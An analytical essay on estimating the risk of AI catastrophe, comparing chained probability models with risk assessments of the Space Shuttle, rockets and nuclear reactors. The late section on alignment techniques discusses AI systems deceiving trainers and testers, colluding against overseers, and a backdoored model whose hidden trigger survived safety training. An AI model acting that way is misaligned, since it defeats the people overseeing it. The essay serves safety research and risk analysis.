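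In March 1979, about six months after the review appeared, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Coolant had escaped through a valve that stuck open, and operators who misunderstood the situation cut back the emergency cooling. The path to this accident was partly known. Lewis and colleagues had pointed out that the Reactor Safety Study ranked small coolant leaks and human error among the important contributors to risk, and had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not properly reflect this. But people could know that leaks and human error were dangerous without knowing how operators could turn a manageable leak into a core melt.

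Carlsmith's premises are much broader than a reactor analyst's accident sequences, so they are less likely to leave out a path entirely. But their breadth also makes their probabilities harder to judge, because each premise covers many mechanisms that nobody has worked out in detail.

### Does survival or catastrophe need more to go right?

Soares thinks that few paths lead to survival, and that Carlsmith's chain wrongly makes catastrophe look like the outcome with few paths. In his comments on the report, he gives 85%, 95% and 95% to the premises of Carlsmith's three-step version, which multiply to 77%. His quick estimates for the six-step version multiply to 69%. He believes the real probability is higher than either figure, partly because the premises exclude some catastrophes. When Carlsmith asked for examples, Soares mainly named accidental deployment, along with strange and surprising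 ways that one condition or another could be violated.

On these numbers, missing routes explain little of the disagreement between Carlsmith and Soares. Putting Soares's probabilities into Carlsmith's six steps raises the overall probability of catastrophe from 5% to 69% without adding any new routes.

Soares made his wider argument in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, posted under his username, So8res (2022). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Soares lists more than a dozen things that need to go right. For example, a leading developer must have a workable plan for using AGI to prevent disaster, and enough time to carry it out. Researchers must notice every fatal problem early enough to solve it. The first teams to build AGI must care about alignment, tell real solutions from false ones and keep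 the technology from leaking.

Soares calls catastrophe disjunctive, meaning that if survival requires A, B and C, the failure of any one of them is enough for catastrophe. He puts the chance of ruin from misaligned AI alone, excluding misuse, at more than 90% within the lifetimes of people now alive.

The logic is correct, but it has the same weakness as Carlsmith's chain. A long list makes survival unlikely only if survival requires everything on it. Soares had earlier illustrated the idea with three conditions for surviving to 2070: at least 20 years to prepare, fairly easy alignment and a competent research culture. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which he did not offer as his own estimates, give a 22.5% chance that all three hold. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and that a less competent research community might still solve an easy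 problem.

Soares accepts part of this objection for his longer list. He says the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate probabilities, because a good enough technical solution could make up for poor coordination, and success with one problem would be evidence that people can handle the others. He still thinks the chance is low because humanity seems generally incompetent at this kind of task, and he cites the US government's response to COVID-19 as an example. His estimate therefore depends mostly on one broad judgement about competence. Listing more conditions makes the consequences of that judgement clearer but adds little independent evidence for it.

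A commenter on the post objected that catastrophe also requires a misaligned AI system to defeat humanity, which Soares had left out. In a fault tree, an OR gate would combine the possible failures of Soares's conditions, and an AND gate above it would combine the result with this further event. Suppose there is a 90% chance that at least one condition fails. If AI systems then disempower humanity with probability 40%, as in Carlsmith's fifth premise, the chance of catastrophe is 36%. With the superforecasters' 5%, it is 4.5%. The 40% and 5% estimates both assume that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, so they may be too high when all anyone knows is that a condition has failed.

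Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, answered that early AGI systems could be expected to win because human intelligence is so far below what is possible. He noted that in Go, a professional last beat a leading program only about a year after a program first beat a professional. But a Go program does not need money, factories or anyone's cooperation, so the example is weak evidence about how easily an AI system could take control of the world. Soares's argument is strongest as a warning that many different mistakes could produce dangerous AI, and it gives much weaker support to the claim that any one of them would be fatal.

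Lifland makes a related argument that forecasters should look for "win conditions" in the future of AI, meaning situations in which nobody is likely to deploy a system that disempowers humanity. The term comes from strategy board games, where players look for positions from which they are very likely to win. Working through Carlsmith's premises may instead lead people to picture one dangerous system and forget how many developers have to avoid building one. If ten developers each had an independent 5% chance of deploying such a system, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 40%.

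Carlsmith agreed that reaching this kind of safety matters and that his report could have emphasised it more. But he thought that estimating the chance of a good future would bring in too many other issues, such as the misuse of aligned AI and risks unrelated to AI. Lifland replied that one could leave those issues out and still ask which situations would be stable. His reply is reasonable, and his question is a useful check on a low estimate. Someone who gives catastrophe a 5% chance should be able to explain how humanity avoids it in the other 95% of futures. However, humanity could reach 2070 without either a catastrophe or lasting safety, so the chance of failing to reach safety by then is higher than the chance of catastrophe.

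Carlsmith defends his chain mainly by saying that he would be much less worried if one of its premises turned out to be false. He told Soares that he did not think scenarios outside the premises came close to accounting for more than half the probability of a power-seeking catastrophe. The correction could still be large. If those scenarios account for a third of the total probability, the total is one and a half times the product of the chain's probabilities. If they account for half, the total is twice the product, a significant difference by the Lewis review's standard.

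His defence is fairly strong for the routes that he and his critics have discussed, because most of those routes seem to need unusual carelessness or bad luck. But it barely applies to routes that none of them has imagined. Carlsmith worries that his argument describes "a very specific way things could go", and that visions of the future like this are usually wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them considered. That is a good reason to lower the probability that all his premises are true, but it doesn't show that the futures outside the chain are safe.

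### What a lower bound can be used for

Newer models of AI risk tend to cover narrower subjects in more detail, but they can also leave out paths to failure. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts in fields including AI safety, cybersecurity and risk modelling. It suggests that many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds, because analysts can model only a small part of the possible risks.

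There is no objective test for when a set of scenarios is large enough. Coverage is incomplete even in cybersecurity, where analysts have well-established lists of attack methods. Coverage is harder still to judge for loss of control over AI, which has no historical cases. The Lewis group could at least search reactor records for warning events, whereas Jackson and colleagues say that near misses relevant to AI catastrophe are not well documented.

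The workshop's conclusion is a judgement by experts, and nobody has measured how much the models omit. It also applies only if the estimate for the modelled part is not too high. Jackson and colleagues sensibly consider such estimates useful for finding the most important known routes and comparing interventions, but less suitable for setting risk thresholds or giving assurance that a system is safe. A sound lower bound can show that a risk is too high. If the acceptable limit is 1% and one scenario alone has a probability of 2%, adding more scenarios cannot bring the total under the limit. But a lower bound of 0.5% does not show that the total is below 1%.

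A comparison of interventions can also mislead if one of them affects a path outside the model. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) discusses the tension between controlling AI and distributing it widely. Restricting the most capable models to governments or trusted organisations may reduce some dangers, but it can worsen the concentration of power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of losing control to AI is 5% and the chance of a small group using AI to seize power is 3%, with no overlap. If new restrictions lower the risk of losing control to 3% but raise the risk of a power grab to 6%, an analyst who models only loss of control will report an improvement of two percentage points, even though the combined risk has risen from 8% to 9%.

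## How large the missing part proved in rockets and reactors

Engineers who built risk models for rockets and reactors later saw how those machines failed, so they can estimate how much the models missed. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) collected the evidence in the NASA-funded study *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*. They found that the total risk of a new and complex system was commonly about five times the risk analysts had identified and rated correctly.

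They call the rest unknown and underappreciated risks, failures that an assessment missed or rated far too low. Both accidents that destroyed a Space Shuttle in flight came from underappreciated risks. In 1986 hot gas leaked past a seal in one of *Challenger*'s boosters and ruptured the fuel tank. In 2003 *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth because insulating foam had punctured its wing during launch. Engineers knew that the seals could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the spacecraft. They rated both dangers too low, partly because earlier flights had succeeded and partly because nobody had properly checked the damage models over the full range of flight conditions.

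### Running the Shuttle's risk model backwards

To measure what analysts had missed, Benjamin and colleagues needed an estimate of the Shuttle's true risk at each date. Hamlin (2011) had produced one in *Shuttle Risk Progression* by applying NASA's final Shuttle PRA to the vehicle as it had been on earlier flights. That PRA drew on 30 years of flights and both accidents.

Benjamin and colleagues then repeated the calculation as if the accidents had not happened. They assigned the low probabilities from the end of the programme to debris striking the Shuttle during launch and to a booster motor failing catastrophically. This lowers the estimated chance of losing the crew on the first flight from 1 in 12 to 1 in 42. The full estimate is about five times the reduced one just before the 25th flight, *Challenger*'s last, and about three times before the 87th.

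The reduced estimate is a reconstruction, because nobody had made a detailed probabilistic risk assessment of the Shuttle by 1986. It assumes that a good assessment would have rated the two dangers about as low as later analysts did, after engineers had dealt with them. Analysts in 1986 might have done better or worse than this assumes.

The full estimate has a problem too, because sources give different figures for the first flights. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, relays a newspaper report that NASA's study put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16. Orr (2015), in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*, cites Hamlin's study as putting it at 1 in 12 for the first flight.

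Ejection seats probably explain the difference. Each of the first four flights carried two people in ejection seats, and Hamlin's scenarios for the first flight include failures in which the seats do not save the crew. The chart of Hamlin's results also has a separate bar for the fifth flight. Most likely, 1 in 12 applies to the first four flights and 1 in 9 to the next five, and the newspaper merged the two groups.

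If these figures are right, NASA had only about an 8% chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss, as it did. NASA may have been lucky, or the hindsight estimate may be too high. If the true risk per flight was half that estimate, the chance of 24 successes was 29%, and the total risk was only about two and a half times the known risk before *Challenger*'s last flight. The factor of five is therefore rough even for the Shuttle, the most carefully analyzed rocket in the study.

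### What people had forecast

The factor of five compares the true risk with what a competent PRA might have shown. Some actual forecasts were much further off. Benjamin and colleagues list most of these in a longer version of their paper, and the figures for managers and engineers come from the newspaper report.

| Forecast | Chance of losing the crew on one flight |
|---|---|
| NASA managers, early 1980s | 1 in 100,000 |
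| NASA engineers, early 1980s | 1 in 100 |
| J. H. Wiggins Company, 1982, from engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Weatherwax, 1983, with more use of failure data | 1 in 35 |
| NASA's first in-house PRA, 1995, covering some systems | 1 in 131 |
| Unpublished analysis, 1998 | 1 in 234 |
| Full PRAs, 2003 to 2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |

In hindsight, the risk was about 1 in 10, so the managers' figure was too low by a factor of 10,000 and Weatherwax's by a factor of three or four. *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* traces NASA's poor grasp of the danger back to the Moon programme, when the agency stopped doing risk analysis because the estimates were disturbingly high and might worry the public.

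The shuttle's 24 successful flights before the *Challenger* accident were too few to support the managers' figure. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, pointed out in an appendix to its report that testing a probability of 1 in 100,000 would take an enormous number of flights (Feynman, 1986). By a standard statistical rule, it would take about 300,000 flights without a loss to show with 95% confidence that the risk was that low. At the same confidence level, 24 successes rule out only a risk above about 12%.

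The PRAs that analysts made in the 1990s, after *Challenger*, were still too optimistic. In *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding blame much of this on the omission of human causes, which an analyst will not find by combining the failure rates of valves and engines. Their examples include a Titan rocket that put a satellite into a useless orbit in 1999. Someone had entered an exponent in the flight software as zero instead of one, the software checks missed it, and launch staff who noticed something odd did not follow it up properly.

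By 2009 the forecasts and the record agreed much better. *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview* (Hamlin, Canga and colleagues) compares a calculated risk of 1 in 85 with the record of two losses in 129 flights, or 1 in 65. This is a weak test because the analysts had revised the model after both losses and the record includes the early, more dangerous flights.

Their paper also describes how one mistake can affect several scenarios. After *Columbia*, engineers reassessed how much damage the panels on the front of the wing could take. The reassessment alone would have roughly doubled the calculated risk from tiny meteoroids and orbiting debris, a hazard unrelated to foam. NASA also introduced ways to inspect and repair the Shuttle in orbit and to rescue its crew, which kept the calculated risk from rising that much.

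### Rockets with long failure records

Other rockets have failed often enough for analysts to calculate failure rates. Benjamin and colleagues studied 19 launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1998. Fifteen of them flew at least five times, and 21 of the 75 launches that made up their first five flights failed, or 28%. Over all launches of the 19 systems up to 1999, the failure rate was 7%.

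Most of these programmes had no PRA, so Benjamin and colleagues inferred the known risk from the flight record. In effect, they treated the low, slowly falling failure rate of later flights as the known part and extended it back to the first flight. They found these ratios of total risk to known risk at the start:

- About 10 for Molniya and Soyuz, two closely related Soviet rockets that engineers developed under extreme time pressure early in the Cold War.
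- About 3 for Atlas, an American rocket of the same period that engineers developed under somewhat less pressure.
- About 1 for Delta, which means that almost nothing was missing. Delta's designers started from an older rocket, Thor, which had failed in five of its ten launches in its first year, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable.

These ratios are weaker evidence about PRAs than the Shuttle's. They measure how much a rocket improved, and engineers may have already known about a weakness they had not yet fixed. Other ways of estimating the initial failure rates give significantly different results, both higher and lower. Cross and Vesely also explain in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that PRAs typically describe a mature vehicle, after tests and early flights have exposed many of its faults. Part of the gap therefore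 comes from using an estimate for a mature vehicle to predict the risk of its first flight.

Benjamin and colleagues fitted curves for all four programmes, including the Shuttle, and in each curve the total risk halves after about 40 flights. They attribute the similar pace to a shared policy of removing each cause of failure as soon as it appeared.

Hamlin's results for the Shuttle suggest that the risk changed in steps, which the smooth curve averages over. The risk hardly changed over the first 25 flights, because nobody was dealing with its main causes. The redesign after *Challenger* cut it by about 40%. It later rose by about 80%, when NASA had to stop using Freon to apply the tank's foam and more debris began to hit the spacecraft. Changes after *Columbia* cut it by about 35%. Flying more missions did little to reduce the risk until people understood what was wrong and changed it.

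### The table of margins

Benjamin and colleagues turned their results into suggested margins for new systems. The margin is the missing risk divided by the known risk, so:

total risk = known risk × (1 + margin)

A margin of 4 therefore means that the total is five times the known risk. The suggestions apply before a system's first use, except for the margin of zero:

| Margin | Conditions | Main evidence |
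|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with signs that the risk has levelled off | All four rocket programmes after 125 flights |
| About 1 | Mild time pressure at most; safety ahead of cost and schedule; open management; familiar technology | Delta |
| About 2 | Moderate time pressure; cost and schedule at least as important as safety; somewhat hierarchical management; new technology or designs beyond past experience | Atlas |
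| About 2 | Significant time pressure and new technology, but safety first and open management | The Shuttle, if it had had the improvements made after *Columbia* |
| About 4 | Significant time pressure; cost or schedule at least as important as safety; somewhat hierarchical management; new technology | The Shuttle, with some support from reactors |
| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure; safety well behind cost or schedule; very hierarchical management; technology far beyond past experience | Molniya and Soyuz |

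The table's suggested adjustment doubles the risk estimate even for a system like Delta, whose record showed almost nothing missing. This is a cautious choice that the data do not require.

Each row rests mainly on one rocket, and Benjamin and colleagues described the conditions after they knew how the rockets had performed. Time pressure, weak priorities and new technology also tended to occur together, so four programmes cannot show how much each factor matters. Some independent support for the effect of time pressure comes from a method of estimating human error that multiplies the expected number of mistakes by five when people are constantly short of time.

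Benjamin and colleagues use a ratio instead of adding a fixed amount because measures against a known danger often protect against others as well. After *Columbia*, for example, NASA began photographing the Shuttle in orbit to look for foam damage, and the photographs could also reveal damage from meteoroids. A team that works hard on known risks may therefore reduce unknown ones too, but not if it makes only narrow fixes to the scenarios on its list.

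The suggested margins apply only if the known risk comes from a probabilistic risk assessment that covers the whole system and is consistent with experience of similar systems. An analysis that deliberately ignores important dangers needs a different correction.

### Counting core melts

For reactors, the accident rate can be compared with a forecast published in advance. The Reactor Safety Study estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years and had three accidents in which fuel melted: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is about one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the forecast rate.

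Benjamin and colleagues argue that the gap between the forecast and the actual accident rate was wider at first. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, which is one accident per 2,000 reactor-years, or ten times the forecast. They conclude that the risk at the time of the study was four to ten times what it predicted. The upper figure is less reliable, because ending the count soon after an accident tends to exaggerate the rate.

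Benjamin and colleagues classify only Fukushima as a known risk. At Three Mile Island, operators lacked instruments to show them what was happening, a problem the reactor study had not considered when it estimated the chance of losing emergency cooling. At Chernobyl, operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk analyses did not yet cover. One accident from a known cause in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the forecast, so the reactor study may have been roughly right about the dangers it included. But a single accident is very little evidence, and Benjamin and colleagues admit that some people would call Fukushima an underappreciated risk too.

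Bad luck could also explain part of the gap. If the forecast had been correct for every reactor in the world, there would still have been about a 4% chance of three or more such accidents by the end of 2012. The study covered American reactors, which had one such accident over about 3,840 reactor-years. The forecast implies a 17% chance of at least one over that much operation, so the American record alone does not show that the study was wrong.

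People also disagree about what to count. Siu and colleagues compare several estimates that researchers made after Fukushima. Some count the three damaged reactors there separately, because each had its own core, while others count one accident because one tsunami caused them all. Some include experimental reactors and partial melts from the early years of nuclear power. The choice has a large effect:

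| What is counted | Reactor-years | Rate | Multiple of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three accidents worldwide, with Fukushima as one | 15,080 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 |
| American reactors only, one accident | 3,840 | 1 in 3,840 | 5 |
| Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima | 14,500 | 1 in 3,600 | 5.5 |
| Eleven damaged reactors, including early ones | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 | 15 |
| Reactors of Fukushima's general type, three damaged | 1,900 | 1 in 630 | 32 |

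The last row is the least reliable, because its reactor type was chosen after three reactors of that type had failed in one disaster. Siu and colleagues object to basing regulation on any of these worldwide rates. The rates rely on treating reactors as interchangeable, although PRA estimates for American plants alone differ by more than a factor of ten, and they leave out improvements made after earlier accidents. Siu and colleagues still think that a large gap between the record and the models should prompt analysts to re-examine their methods.

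Later research suggests that missing paths are a larger problem than bad inputs. According to Siu and colleagues, component failure rates in PRAs have broadly matched operating experience, and early analysts who relied on expert judgement overestimated the frequency of initiating events. But analysts expanded their fire models after the Browns Ferry accident, and a French study found that a shut-down reactor can sometimes have about as much risk of core damage as one at full power. In such a case, an analyst who considers only full power misses about half the risk.

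EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, compared its own reviews of the Reactor Safety Study with the Lewis review. It judged that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high and could not be too low by a factor of four or more, but that its error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13.

If the claim about the average applied to core melts, the true rate would have been about one in 240,000 reactor-years. Even one accident by 2012 would then have been surprising, and three would have been almost impossible unless foreign reactors were far more dangerous than American ones. The claim about the error bars has held up much better. The worldwide rate was about four times the forecast, which is near the edge of the range EPRI thought possible, and a wider range would have prepared people for it.

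### Multiplying AI estimates

A good probabilistic risk assessment of the early Shuttle would have understated the risk by a factor of about five. If a chained estimate of AI catastrophe were too low by the same factor, Carlsmith's 5.1% would become about 26%, and Lifland's 30% would become an impossible 150%. A factor of ten, as for early Soyuz, would turn 20% into 200%. Multiplication gives sensible answers for rare failures because their probabilities are far below 100%, but many estimates of AI catastrophe are too high for it.

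Multiplying the odds avoids impossible answers. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it will not happen. For 20%, they are 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. Ten times this is 2.5, which converts back to a probability of 2.5 / 3.5, or 71%. The two methods give these results for the products of several people's premises:

| Estimate | Product | 5 × probability | 5 × odds | 10 × probability | 10 × odds |
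|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.2% | 1% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Carlsmith | 5.1% | 26% | 21% | 51% | 35% |
| Carlsmith, if the first two premises are true | 9.9% | 49% | 35% | 99% | 52% |
| Lifland | 30% | impossible | 68% | impossible | 81% |

Multiplying the odds always gives a probability below 100%, but that probability may still be wrong. The Shuttle's rise from about 2% to 10% is a factor of 5 in probability and 5.4 in odds, so the choice of scale hardly matters. It matters much more for Molniya and Soyuz, whose fitted curves start at 7.3% for known risks and 72% for all risks, a factor of 10 in probability but 33 in odds. Multiplying Carlsmith's odds by 33 gives 64%, while multiplying them by 10 gives 35%. The same rocket record can therefore support very different corrections, and it does not show which scale would suit AI.

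A more useful check on a multiplier is how likely it makes catastrophe in futures outside the chain. For Carlsmith's total to be five times his product, with his own probabilities unchanged, the chance of catastrophe would have to be 22% in futures where at least one of his first five premises is false. If futures without APS systems are safe, the chance in the rest of those futures would have to be about 34%. Carlsmith's own allowance of one or two percentage points implies a far lower figure. Anyone who multiplies his estimate by five should be able to explain why catastrophe would be so likely if, for example, alignment turns out not to be much harder than building attractive but misaligned systems.

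The engineering evidence gives little help with that question, because a chained model is not the kind of probabilistic risk assessment that the margins require. It follows one path, and there are no similar systems with long records to compare it with. Multiplying the whole product by a larger factor than the Shuttle's to allow for these differences would double-count any unforeseen routes that Carlsmith's broad premises already cover.

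The conditions in the table of margins raise the same problem. AI companies compete to release new systems quickly, and they are scaling up a technology nobody fully understands. These conditions would suggest a margin of 4 or more. But Carlsmith had already considered competition and carelessness when he judged how likely developers were to deploy dangerous systems, so a margin for the same conditions should cover only the effects he left out.

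A multiplier also assumes that the modelled part is about right. Reactor analysts could check component failure rates against operating records, but nobody can yet do this for the chance that a trillion dollars of damage would lead to permanent disempowerment. The superforecasters put that step at 5% and Carlsmith at 40%. Multiplying both overall estimates by five gives 1% and 26%, which leaves the ratio between them unchanged.

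The missing part shrank in engineering because organisations survived the failures, investigated them and changed their designs. Nobody could do this after humanity had permanently lost power, but AI developers can learn from smaller accidents, and Carlsmith expects some to come before any catastrophe. The Shuttle is a discouraging example, since NASA knew about problems with the seals and the foam but made its largest improvements only after crews had died.

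Experience with one machine is also most useful when the next one resembles it. Delta benefited from Thor's failures because the two rockets had much in common. A more capable AI system may do things that none of its predecessors could, including deceiving the people who test it, so a long run of safe releases may be weak evidence that the next will be safe. In the table, the margin can be zero only after at least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system. AI developers may never reach that number if they replace each system with a more capable one every few months.

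## Failures and estimates that go wrong together

A model can include every path to a disaster and still give the wrong probability if it treats connected things as independent. This mistake takes two forms, which people often confuse.

Several safeguards may fail for the same reason, as when a fire burns through the cables of both a pump and its backup. Engineers call this common-cause failure. Even when the pumps have no physical connection, an analyst may have estimated both failure rates from the same data, so if one estimate is too low, the other is too. Engineers call this state-of-knowledge correlation. The two problems need different fixes, because moving the cables apart doesn't improve the estimates and better data doesn't reduce the danger from fire.

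### The beta factor

The simplest model of common-cause failure adds one number to a risk assessment. The beta factor is the share of a component's failures that come from causes it has in common with its backups:

β = rate of shared failures / rate of all failures

Suppose that two safeguards each fail 1 time in 100. If they are independent, both fail 1 time in 10,000. If a tenth of the failures are shared, each safeguard's 1% consists of 0.1% from shared causes and 0.9% from its own faults. Both safeguards fail if a shared cause strikes or if each happens to fail by itself:

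P(both fail) ≈ 0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.00108

This is about 1 in 900, or eleven times the figure for independent safeguards. Nearly all of it comes from the shared causes, so extra safeguards of the same kind add very little:

| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 900 |
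| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |

A tenth is a realistic share. In his lecture slides, Apostolakis shows typical beta factors for reactor equipment such as pumps, valves and diesel generators, on a scale that ends at 0.2. He also reports a beta factor of 0.13 for the Space Shuttle orbiter, which analysts estimated from 474 reports of in-flight problems.

The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every component in the group. In a group of three pumps, a cause might disable only two. A fuller model gives each combination of pumps its own probability, but the analyst then has to estimate all of them. Engineers model some shared causes explicitly, including fires and earthquakes, and use the beta factor for the rest.

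### The fire at Browns Ferry

The Browns Ferry fire of March 1975 was the most serious accident at an American commercial reactor until then. Human error started the fire, which disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent. Builders had broken the rules for keeping cables apart, which were meant to stop a fire in one cable tray from disabling both a system and its backup.

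Seven of the reactor's eleven pressure relief valves failed early in the fire, and the other four failed after five and a half hours. Operators could then no longer keep the pressure low, and their only source of water was a pump meant for another purpose and too small for the long term. Workers repaired the valves in time and the reactor shut down safely.

The Reactor Safety Study later calculated the chance that the last four valves would have failed sooner, when the reactor needed more water. It assumed that they failed at random, with an average life of five and a half hours, and got 63%. But Lewis and colleagues point out that the valves ran on compressed air from a shared tank, which had run out because operators kept using the valves. They add that the same calculation would give a car that had just travelled 250 miles on a full tank a 15% chance of travelling 500 miles on the next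 one.

The Reactor Safety Study allowed for common causes of failure only within event trees that its analysts had selected for other reasons. They had dropped trees that seemed unlikely to lead to a core melt, but a common cause could make a sequence in one of those trees much more likely by defeating several protections at once. Lewis and colleagues were therefore not convinced that the study had covered common causes, and gave this as one reason for believing its error bounds were far too narrow.

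They suggested concentrating on the events that start such failures, because most of these are known and there are few enough to list. Their own list has eight entries:

- fire
- earthquakes
- acts of violence
- explosions and flying objects
- massive electrical failure
- human error
- floods and tsunamis
- tornadoes and hurricanes

An operator who is well protected against everything on the list does not need to trace each way that, say, a fire could spread through the plant. The weakness of this approach is that "human error" covers many different events, and nobody can protect a plant against all of them the way a wall protects it against a flood.

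Common causes also make it harder to learn from experience. If an accident requires three independent failures, each with a probability of 1 in 100, its probability is one in a million. Over 10,000 occasions, the chance of the accident is about 1%, but each failure should happen about 100 times, giving engineers many chances to study and correct it. A common cause can produce all three failures at once the first time it occurs, and the earlier record of separate failures may contain no sign of it.

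### Do alignment techniques fail together?

AI developers also rely on layers of protection. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether the layers would fail under the same conditions. They imagine ten techniques, each meant to keep an AI system safe by itself and each with a 10% chance of failing. All ten would fail together 1 time in 10 billion if their failures were independent, but 1 time in 10 if their failures were perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques would add no protection.

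The truth probably lies between these extremes, but even slight dependence makes joint failure much more likely. In the beta-factor model, if a tenth of each technique's failures are shared by all ten, the techniques all fail together about 1 time in 100. If only a hundredth are shared, the techniques all fail together about 1 time in 1,000, still ten million times as often as if they were independent.

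Dung and Mai examine seven techniques:

- **Human feedback:** people rate an AI system's answers, and training rewards the kinds they prefer.
- **AI feedback:** another AI system gives the ratings, following written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable system.
- **Debate:** two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find patterns inside a system that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and alter them.
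- **Scientist AI:** a proposed kind of system would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems, and developers train a stronger system on the combined result.

They then judge whether each technique is vulnerable to seven conditions. "Cost" means developers may not accept the expense or the loss of performance. "Capability" means AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps. "Deception" means systems learn early in training to pretend to be aligned, and "collusion" means they cooperate with each other against their overseers. "Spillover" means emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes a system behave badly in many other ways. "Checking" means judging work is not much easier than doing it. "Generalisation" means a system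 behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Spillover | Checking | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
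| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The first three techniques are inexpensive and fit easily into the way developers already train AI, but they share five vulnerabilities. Using all three therefore gives much less protection than three techniques with separate weaknesses would. Debate and representation engineering make a better pair, since only dangerous generalisation clearly threatens both. It also threatens every other technique except Scientist AI, which developers may reject because it would probably be less capable than ordinary systems for the foreseeable future.

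These are Dung and Mai's judgements, which they call exploratory, and some are doubtful. In their table, they list iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but in their discussion they say it may be prone to both. They also deliberately chose conditions that could affect many techniques, so some overlap is unsurprising. They leave out monitoring, safety testing and government controls, which may fail for other reasons.

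The table also cannot supply a beta factor, because a "yes" means only that a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition. Two techniques with identical rows could still fail mostly at different times if the shared conditions are rare, and a single shared vulnerability could make two techniques nearly always fail together if that condition is likely.

There is some direct evidence that techniques can fail together. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues on models with a hidden "backdoor", which made them misbehave whenever a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. The backdoor could survive the combined use of three standard techniques: human feedback, training on good examples and training against deliberate attacks. The experiment does not show how often such faults arise.

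In a chained model, the probability given to each failure should take into account what would have caused the earlier ones. Suppose catastrophe requires training, testing and monitoring all to fail. A system that is good at deception might defeat all three, so giving each a 10% chance of failure and multiplying to get 1 in 1,000 could understate the risk. If training has failed because the system learned to deceive its trainers, the chance that testing will also fail is probably higher than 10%.

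### Estimates that share an error

Now suppose two valves share no cables, air tank or other cause of failure. They are the same model, and each fails with the same probability p, but nobody knows p exactly. An analyst thinks p is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, which averages 1%.

To find the chance that both valves fail, the analyst should average the squares of the two possible values of p. If p is 0.1%, both fail 1 time in a million, and if p is 1.9%, both fail 361 times in a million. The average is 181 in a million, nearly twice the 100 in a million that comes from squaring the average p of 1%.

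The size of the error follows from the definition of variance, which is the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean. Writing E for an average over everything the analyst thinks possible:

Var(p) = E[(p − E[p])²] = E[p²] − 2E[p]E[p] + E[p]² = E[p²] − E[p]²

Rearranging gives:

E[p²] = E[p]² + Var(p)

In the example, E[p]² is 100 in a million and the variance is 81 in a million, for a total of 181 in a million. Because variance is never negative, squaring the average can make the answer too low but never too high. The error grows with the analyst's uncertainty and disappears if p is known exactly.

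One valve's failure is evidence about both valves, even though it doesn't cause the other to fail. After seeing one fail, the analyst should think it 95% likely that this model of valve has the higher failure rate, and should raise the probability of the other failing from 1% to 1.8%. Testing many valves of the same model would establish the failure rate and remove this correlation, but it would not remove a common cause such as a shared air tank.

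Song and Kim (2023), in *Model Sensitivity Analysis for the Effect of State-of-Knowledge Correlation*, credit the idea to a 1981 paper by George Apostolakis and Stan Kaplan, *Pitfalls in Risk Calculations*. Song and Kim work out the effect for a lognormal distribution, which engineers often use for failure rates that could be wrong by a large factor in either direction. Its spread is usually given as an error factor. An error factor of 10 means that the analyst is 90% sure the true rate lies between a tenth of the middle estimate and ten times it.

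If σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the failure rate, the error factor is e^(1.645σ). For n components with the same unknown rate, the correct average is larger than the naive one by this ratio:

E[pⁿ] / E[p]ⁿ = e^(n(n−1)σ²/2)

An error factor of 10 gives a σ of about 1.4. For two components, the ratio is then e^1.96, or about 7. It rises very quickly with more components:

| Error factor | Two components | Three components |
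|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 times | 3.8 times |
| 5 | 2.6 times | 18 times |
| 10 | 7.1 times | about 360 times |

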